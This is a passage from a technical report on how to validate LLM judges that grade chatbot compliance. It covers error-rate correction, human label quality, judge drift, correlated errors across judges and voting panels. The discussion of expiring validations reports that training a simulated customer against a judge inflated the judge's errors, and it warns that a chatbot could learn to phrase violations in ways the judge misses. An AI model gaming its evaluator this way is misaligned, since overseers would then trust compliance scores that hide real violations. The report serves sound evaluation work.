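| 25% | 21% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 5% | 171%, which is impossible |
| 2.2% | none, because the formula divides by zero |

A team that hasn't measured the catch rate could justify almost any estimate of the violation rate. The closer the catch rate is to the false-fail rate, the less information the judge's verdicts carry and the more the formula magnifies errors in its inputs. For Mishra and colleagues' judge, the two rates differ by only 17 percentage points, so a one-point change in the share of cases it fails would move the estimate by almost six points. If it failed 72% of a new batch, which is below its false-fail rate, the estimated violation rate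 would be negative.

A confidence interval for the corrected violation rate has to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Suppose the team measured those rates on 500 labelled responses, where the judge caught 25 of 50 violations and wrongly failed 10 of 450 compliant responses. The judge then failed 700 of 10,000 new responses, or 7%. Correcting for its errors raises the estimated violation rate to 10%, which is outside the ordinary 95% interval of 6.5% to 7.5%. An approximate interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates and in the 7% runs from 6% to 14%. Lee and colleagues' paper on reporting judge-based scores recommends intervals that reflect both the scored responses and the labelled ones.

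But if the 500 labelled responses are a random sample of the same 10,000, the team could estimate the violation rate from the human labels alone. People found violations in 10% of the sample, with an interval from 7.4% to 12.6%, which is narrower than the corrected interval. The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful when the labels come from somewhere else, such as an earlier month's responses or a set with extra violations. The team then has to assume that the judge's error rates are the same on the 10,000 responses as on the labelled ones.

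A method called prediction-powered inference combines both kinds of data when the labelled responses are a random sample of the material. It starts from the judge's fail rate on all $N$ responses and adds the average difference between human and judge on the $n$ labelled ones:

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} (H_k - J_k)$$

$J$ is 1 if the judge fails a response, and $H$ is 1 if the human label is "violation". In the example, the judge failed 7% of all responses. Among the labelled responses, humans found 50 violations and the judge failed 35, a difference of 3 percentage points. Adding this difference to the 7% again gives an estimate of 10%, with an interval from 7.6% to 12.4%.

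That is barely narrower than the interval from human labels alone, because a judge that misses half the violations adds little information. With a catch rate of 95% and a false-fail rate of 0.5%, the interval would shrink to between 9% and 11%. If the judge passes everything, every $J$ is zero and the estimate is the same as the one from human labels alone. The formula still works in this case because it never divides by $s - f$, which would be zero.

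### Correcting several judges together

Jain and colleagues used a regression to correct 14 judges at once in their study of programming feedback. In this report's notation, the share of model $i$'s feedback that judge $j$ fails should be

$$q_{ij} = v_i s_j + (1 - v_i) f_j$$

When 14 models are each judged by all 14, the regression has 196 observed shares of fail verdicts from which to estimate 42 unknowns: a violation rate for each model, and a catch rate $s_j$ and false-fail rate $f_j$ for each judge. It can't recover these rates without human labels, even though there are more observations than unknowns. Doubling every violation rate and halving every difference $s_j - f_j$, with $f_j$ held fixed, leaves all 196 shares unchanged. The verdicts alone therefore can't show whether violations are rare and usually caught or more common and often missed.

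Human labels remove the ambiguity. The regression fits values to the observed shares and penalizes estimates that depart from the rates people measured on the labelled models. Jain and colleagues gave errors in the catch rate ten times as much weight as errors in the share of valid feedback that a judge accepts. They had complete human labels for six models. When they used none of these labels, the largest error in a model's estimated accuracy averaged 15.8 percentage points. With labels for one model, the method did about as well as the best voting scheme, and with labels for five, its estimate of the sixth model's accuracy was off by 1.2 points on average.

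That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the six models had similar accuracies. Five were between 92.8% and 95.4%, and the sixth was 86.5%. Guessing each model's accuracy as the average of the other five would have missed by only 2.3 points. Labelling also takes a lot of time, with people spending about 200 hours on five of the models. And the method relies on a judge's error rates being the same for every model. Fiedler's results make that doubtful, because Mistral Large judged one model's answers much more accurately than another's.

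### When people disagree or make mistakes

A sceptic could object that human labels are themselves unreliable, so disagreement with them doesn't prove that the judge is wrong. Han and colleagues respond by using human disagreement as the benchmark. Three people scored each of 1,994 answers against a reference answer, as wrong, partly right or right, and the average kappa between two people was 0.801. The researchers asked whether each of 54 judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another:

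$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. Han and colleagues called a judge human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1, and 23 judges qualified. They used kappa because a judge can rank answers just as people do while scoring them all too low. In their illustration, such a judge has a correlation of 0.95 with people but a kappa of only 0.45. One weakness of the test is that three people form only three pairs, so the standard deviation is calculated from just three kappas.

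Four more judges scored above 1, meaning they agreed with people better than people agreed with one another. Han and colleagues say that this could indicate greater reliability or oversimplification. An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose 4 responses in 100 are violations. Each annotator misses one of them and wrongly flags four compliant responses, and no two annotators make the same mistake. Any two annotators will then agree on 90 responses. A perfect judge will agree with each annotator on 95, and a judge that passes every response will agree with each on 93, so both will agree with the annotators more often than the annotators agree with one another.

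The same problem affects the alternative annotator test, which is used to decide whether a judge could replace a person. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining annotators. The judge qualifies if it does about as well as the person in at least half of these comparisons, usually with some allowance because it is cheaper. If matching is measured by raw agreement, the judge that passes everything would beat every annotator in the example. A team with rare violations should therefore run the test on a set with enough violations and report the catch rate beside the result.

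Human labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 responses are violations, and people find them all but also mislabel 20 compliant responses as violations. The reference labels then contain 30 violations, two-thirds of them false, and a perfect judge would appear to catch only 33% of violations. To reduce this problem, the team can have someone else reread every labelled violation and a sample of the responses labelled compliant, without seeing the judge's verdicts. Rereading only the cases where the judge and the annotators disagreed would favour the judge, because nobody would correct the errors they shared.

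Human reviewers sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, not because one of them made an error. Hindustan Times describes a chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but omits the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because its facts are right, and another fails it because a citizen could miss the deadline. More careful reading won't settle this, so someone with authority over the rule has to decide what it requires. A misunderstanding that annotators share is harder to notice, because they will agree with one another.

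Even after the rule is clarified, a few responses may have more than one defensible label. "Bring sunscreen", for example, could be read as medical advice or packing advice. The team can report the judge's catch rate on violations that every annotator recognised, and list the disputed responses separately with their votes. Passing a response that split annotators three to two is a much less serious mistake than passing one that recommends a daily dose of ibuprofen.

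How many people should label each response depends on what the team wants to know. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds* reports simulations by Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, based on five collections of human ratings about toxicity, safety and offensiveness. A study generally needed more than ten raters per item to capture the range of opinion, but many items with few raters worked better for comparing a model with the majority label. About 1,000 labels were often enough if the researchers divided them well between items and raters. The medical-advice team mainly needs a majority verdict on as many violations as possible, so it should use two or three annotators per response and ask more people only about disputed responses.

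### When a validation expires

The measured error rates apply to the specific judge model, prompt, parser, rule text and kind of material tested. Changing any of these, including by adding other rules to the prompt, can change the error rates.

The judge can also change without the team doing anything. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance for Reliable Enterprise Evals* reports that results from identical tests varied by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The company partly blames providers' changes to their models, and notes that users often can't select a fixed version. Scale AI ran these experiments itself and published them to introduce its own solution, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

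The team can detect such changes by keeping its labelled responses and rerunning the judge on them at regular intervals and after every update. This requires no new human labels. If the judge caught 45 of 50 violations in March and catches 30 of the same 50 in June, the old catch rate no longer applies.

Checking the judge on an old chatbot's responses doesn't show how it will handle a new chatbot, which may phrase medical advice in ways the old one never did. The team therefore needs fresh labels when it replaces the chatbot or when users start asking different kinds of question. A validation also stops being reliable if developers train a system to score well with the judge. As Mishra and colleagues trained one of their simulated customers, the number of unconfirmed booking changes that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but code that checked the same rule confirmed none of them.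 The training had increased the judge's errors. A chatbot trained to pass a lenient judge could likewise learn to give medical advice in forms the judge misses.

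## What repeated runs and further judges add

Human labels take time, so a team may try a quicker check, such as running the judge again on the same responses or sending them to a different model. Either check can expose mistakes, because a pass and a fail on the same response can't both be right. But verdicts that agree may still all be wrong.

### Repeatable verdicts and correct verdicts

Repeatability is how often a judge gives the same verdict when it scores the same response again. A judge that passes everything is perfectly repeatable. If the medical-advice team runs such a judge ten times, it will collect 1,000 passes and know no more about the catch rate than it did after the first 100. The overly strict judge in the flight-booking study also usually repeated its verdicts, but it disagreed with people on most cases.

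Repeated runs show how much a verdict depends on chance. Suppose a judge has a 20% chance of failing a particular response on each run. It will probably pass the response in a single run, but ten independent runs will produce at least one fail 89% of the time. That fail proves that the judge doesn't always return "pass", and gives the team a borderline response to read. If ten runs at a non-zero temperature produce no fails, the team still can't tell whether the judge always returns "pass" or the responses are clearly compliant.

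### Why one judge cannot reveal its own errors

A lenient judge's scores alone don't reveal its errors, because a missed violation is recorded as a pass and looks exactly like a correct one. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always adds two kilograms gives steady readings, and finding the error takes a known weight or a second scale.

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested whether statistics from classical test theory, a framework psychologists use to assess exams, avoid this problem. One of these statistics, KR-20, measures internal consistency, or whether people who pass one exam item tend to pass the others. It needs only one run and no correct answers, so it appeals to teams whose judge scores responses against a checklist.

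Zhu used prepared sentences to assemble 210 short answers to 15 science questions. Each question had a checklist of ten claims, and each answer stated a random selection of them, so Zhu knew exactly which claims each answer contained. Where a claim was missing, the answer often had a sentence on the same topic with different content. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each answer stated each claim on its checklist, and returned a full set of readable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers.

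For a checklist of $K$ items, the statistic is

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $p_j$ is the share of responses that pass item $j$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Anyone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have given almost the same mark to a judge that never makes a mistake.

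Claude Haiku accepted 10.4% of the claims that were absent from the answers and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If each claim is treated as a rule that the answer must satisfy, the catch rate was 89.6% and the false-fail rate was 0.1%. In one case, the judge accepted the claim that a refrigerator's coolant passes through an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve. Nearly all the errors were lenient, which KR-20 did not show.

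The close match between 0.522 and 0.523 was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered in particular answers and questions, which raised it back. Zhu's simulations show more convincingly that KR-20 is a poor guide to a judge's error rate. With the error rate fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were all about equally complete to 0.68 when they varied widely. A judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate got nearly the same coefficient (0.451 and 0.457) when the second scored a more varied set of answers.

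All the variation that KR-20 measures comes from the responses and the checklist items. The judge and its prompt stay the same, so the data can't separate the judge's contribution from the rest. Two other statistics that Zhu examined had a similar problem and were well below perfect for the correct verdicts. For the medical-advice team, KR-20 is undefined, because the formula needs at least two items and some variation in the scores.

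Zhu tested one judge on answers that repeated the checklist's sentences word for word, so the judge's error rate would probably be higher on real rules. The argument about KR-20 does not depend on that rate.

Zhu recommends varying the wording of the judge's instructions to find out how much its verdicts depend on the wording, and warns that three versions are too few for a precise estimate. Rewording can reveal errors that repeated runs miss. For example, reversing the question would expose a judge that always answers "yes", even without human labels. But a judge that doesn't recognise medical advice will pass everything under both wordings.

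### The same responses under different judges

Scoring the same responses with a second judge shows how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. Rhodes and Singer saved every response and judge prompt in their study of regulations and company policies, so they could change the judge and keep everything else the same. Their main judge was Claude Opus 4.5, and they then had Gemini 3.7 Flash re-score 1,732 of the saved records and GPT-5.4 re-score 940. The compliance score runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to rules with words like "must" than to those with "should". The table shows how each system's score under the other judges differed from its score under Claude Opus.

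| System under test | Change with Gemini 3.7 Flash | Change with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.020 | −0.053 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.045 | −0.090 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.024 | −0.084 |
| GPT-4o | +0.090 | −0.093 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.058 | −0.104 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.109 | −0.107 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.087 | −0.154 |

Gemma 2 9B's score differed by 0.216 between the most lenient and the strictest judge, although they scored the same responses. The order of the systems barely changed. The two replacement judges ordered all 21 pairs of the seven systems the same way as each other, and both disagreed with Claude Opus on only one pair, whose scores were 0.02 apart. Rhodes and Singer conclude that a user can rank systems with confidence but should quote an absolute score only with its range across judges.

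The judges also disagreed about how often GPT-4o broke the strict rules in OpenAI's Model Spec. On the 40 test prompts that all three scored, Claude Opus marked 14 responses as violations (35.0%), Gemini marked 9 (22.5%) and GPT-5.4 marked 17 (42.5%). Gemini and GPT-5.4 must therefore have disagreed on at least eight responses.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure for GPT-4o, 70.7%, which is the share of these rules with a violation in at least one response. Rhodes and Singer tested each rule with up to four prompts, from a direct request to one that pressed the model to break the rule. On the full set, Claude Opus found violations in 58 of 160 responses, or 36.2%. Counting by rule gives a higher figure because one violation is enough for a rule to count as failed. A more lenient judge would probably have lowered both figures.

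The same comparison for Claude Haiku 4.5 closely resembled the medical-advice team's situation. Claude Opus and Gemini, two judges from different companies, found no violations in its responses to 27 prompts about strict rules in Anthropic's specification, but GPT-5.4 reported one. That could be a violation the other two judges missed or a mistake by GPT-5.4. Someone would have to read the response to find out, because the study's human annotator checked whether the rules applied to AI systems, not whether the verdicts were right.

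Ahmed and colleagues found smaller differences between GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini was consistently the most lenient and GPT-4.1 usually the strictest. Two judges' scores for the same model and set of rules could differ by more than 0.09. When each company's model judged its own responses against the company's rules, Anthropic scored 0.816 and OpenAI 0.759, a gap of 0.057. Changing the judge could therefore shift a score by more than the gap between two companies' models.

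Human labels did not show which judge was most accurate. Three people labelled 60 responses, but the kappas between them ranged from −0.02 to 0.23. The sample was small, and most responses complied, which lowers kappa.

### Errors that judges share

Averaging several judges' scores evens out their differences, but not the mistakes they share. Under one of OpenAI's rules, models should prevent imminent harm, and offer general advice with a disclaimer instead of detailed instructions. A user reported that a friend was unconscious beside a pool and asked how to perform CPR. Three models explained the steps, and all three judges used by Ahmed and colleagues marked every explanation as a violation. The researchers think the judges followed the rule's narrow wording and missed its purpose. The rule may be partly at fault, but averaging the three verdicts would not have revealed the problem.

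Language models share mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same text and developers often train them in similar ways. In an evaluation they usually receive the same prompt too, so an ambiguous rule or a missing message can mislead them all. People also share mistakes with each other, especially after the same training session, but their errors are less likely to match a model's. Agreement between an LLM judge and a person is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between two models. A person who wrote the rule can also explain what they meant by it.

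*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports how strongly a judge's errors correlate across repeated runs. Each judge ran several times at a temperature of 0.7, choosing the answer that better followed an instruction. A correlation of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that every run makes the same ones. The correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models.

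Extra votes therefore improved accuracy very little. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, always worse than guessing between two answers. Yang and colleagues also combined judges from different families, but these panels did worse than independent voters would have. Mixing families thus does not guarantee independent errors when all the judges receive the same prompt.

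The design effect used earlier for ten rules on the same response also applies to several judges. If the average correlation between the errors of $K$ judges is $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was 0.391, so nine judges were worth only 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.206, which made ten judges worth 3.51. Adding judges cannot raise the effective number above $1/\rho$, which is about 2.6 at the first correlation and 4.9 at the second.

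### Three judges voting

Suppose a response breaks the medical-advice rule, and each of three judges has a 60% chance of failing it. If their errors are independent, at least two of them fail it with probability

$$3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 + 0.6^3 = 0.648$$

and all three pass it with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority catches 60% of violations, as one judge would, and all three miss the other 40%.

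Yang and colleagues model the cases in between by letting some items be harder than others. Each item has its own chance of a correct verdict, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters $\alpha = ps$ and $\beta = (1-p)s$, where $p$ is a single judge's accuracy and $s = 1/\rho - 1$. This model predicted the accuracy of their repeated-run panels to within 2 percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave errors of 8 to 9 points. The table shows the model's results for the three judges, using each judge's catch rate as $p$.

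| Correlation between errors | Majority catches the violation | All three judges miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 6.4% |
| 0.39 | 61.3% | 18.7% |
| 0.70 | 60.3% | 29.3% |
| 0.95 | 60.0% | 38.2% |

The correlations come from other tasks, so those for rule compliance could be higher or lower. If the correlation between runs of one judge were 0.95, three runs would split on fewer than 4% of violations, so three pass verdicts would be hardly more reassuring than one.

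Majority voting can make a panel of lenient judges miss more violations than a single judge would. If three independent judges each catch 25% of violations, a majority vote catches only about 16%, because two judges rarely catch the same violation.

Adding independent judges would make it possible to estimate each judge's error rates from the pattern of disagreements alone, using methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. But the standard version assumes that errors are independent, so it will treat a violation that every judge misses as a compliant response. It also can't estimate error rates if three judges each pass all 100 responses, because there are no disagreements to use.

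### A kappa of 0.90 between two models

*Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) used a second judge to support a large study of harmful requests. Five open models received requests for help in seven areas, including human trafficking and surveillance. Gemma 3 27B scored how much harmful guidance each response gave. The paper defines "compliance" as giving the user substantial help, so a higher compliance rate means more violations. The rate ranged from 14.7% for trafficking to 85.7% for surveillance.

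Llama 3.3 70B re-scored 140 of the responses with matching scales. The two judges agreed on 94.9% of the pass-or-fail verdicts, for a kappa of 0.90. Chance agreement was therefore about 50%, so both verdicts were common and a shortage of violations did not distort the kappa. Agreement was lowest for elections, at 85%. The judges gave identical five-point harm scores only 63.0% of the time, but their scores were within one point of each other 97.8% of the time.

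This is good evidence that the results don't depend on quirks of Gemma. Another judge with the same instructions would probably have found a similar gap between trafficking and surveillance. The kappa is much weaker evidence that the rates are right. Suppose 60 of 100 responses give harmful help, and both judges catch the same 42 and pass everything else. Their kappa would be 1, but both would report a violation rate of 42% instead of 60%.

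Bugaud calls the lack of human validation the study's most significant limitation, because both judges may share blind spots. Bugaud is less careful in the conclusion, writing that the second judge "confirms measurement robustness". That is fair if robustness means that two models give similar verdicts, but comparing them can't establish either model's catch rate.

### Majority vote and minority veto

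A panel can use a minority veto, where a response fails if a small number of judges fail it, even if most pass it. This suits lenient judges because they fail responses less often than they pass them, and their fails may be more informative.

Jain and colleagues used their 14 judges of programming feedback to compare majority voting with a veto by any four judges. Majority voting caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. The veto caught 30.9%, but wrongly failed 4.5% of the valid feedback. The veto's $d'$ is about 1.2, compared with about 1.1 for the single judges discussed earlier, so the 14 judges together were only slightly better at telling valid from invalid feedback.

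In 1,000 pieces of feedback, about 75 would be invalid. The veto would catch 23 of them and wrongly fail about 42 valid ones, so 36% of the pieces it failed would be invalid. If 1% were invalid, it would catch 3 of the 10 and wrongly fail about 45 valid ones.

The veto can still produce a good estimate of the overall rate. In this example it fails 65 pieces of feedback, close to the 75 that are invalid, because its false fails offset most of the violations it misses. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four based on how closely the panel estimated each model's share of valid feedback. The largest error at that threshold was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for majority voting. A team that wants to find individual violations should look at the catch rate instead.

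Choosing the threshold also required human labels. The best number of votes could change with different judges or a different violation rate, so the team can't simply copy the four-out-of-fourteen rule.

Requiring fewer votes to fail feedback catches more violations, but the amount of valid feedback wrongly failed rises quickly. The 14 judges unanimously passed only about 58% of the valid feedback, so letting any single judge veto could wrongly fail as much as 42% of it. They also unanimously passed more than a quarter of the invalid feedback, and no voting rule can catch those cases.

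Anyone combining votes from several judges must also decide how to treat missing ones. Jain and colleagues' majority rule required enough judges to call the feedback valid, so missing verdicts counted against validity. This produced an error of up to 14.8 percentage points before the researchers repaired their data. The veto was much less sensitive to missing verdicts because it counts only actual fails. But if a judge tends to return unreadable output when it detects a violation, the veto will lose the fail votes it depends on.

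### When a second judge is worth its price

A second judge costs very little to run. Ahmed and colleagues paid between about $0.0003 and $0.0073 per verdict, so another judge at those prices could score the team's 100 responses for at most 73 cents, about what they paid a human rater for three minutes of work. The time people spend reading the responses that the second judge fails costs more than running it.

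The team should first test any candidate second judge on its known violations and compliant controls. Suppose the first judge catches 12 of 20 known violations. A second judge that catches the same 12 adds nothing on this test, while one that catches 6 of the 8 missed violations raises the combined total to 18. The second judge must also pass most of the compliant controls, or people will spend their time reviewing compliant cases that it wrongly failed. A model from another company is a sensible first candidate, but its results on these test cases matter more than which company made it.

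If the second judge marks 6 of the 100 real responses as violations, someone can read those 6 in a few minutes, and one confirmed violation disproves the claim of 100% compliance. This is the best reason for the medical-advice team to add a second judge, and it holds even if that judge is no more accurate overall than the first.

A second judge is also useful for comparing chatbots, because a ranking that holds under two judges is less likely to depend on one judge's biases. When the only result is a single score of 100%, a second judge that also passes all 100 responses adds much less, particularly if both judges use the same prompt and parser. The team would then learn more from an hour of labelling responses than from adding a third judge.
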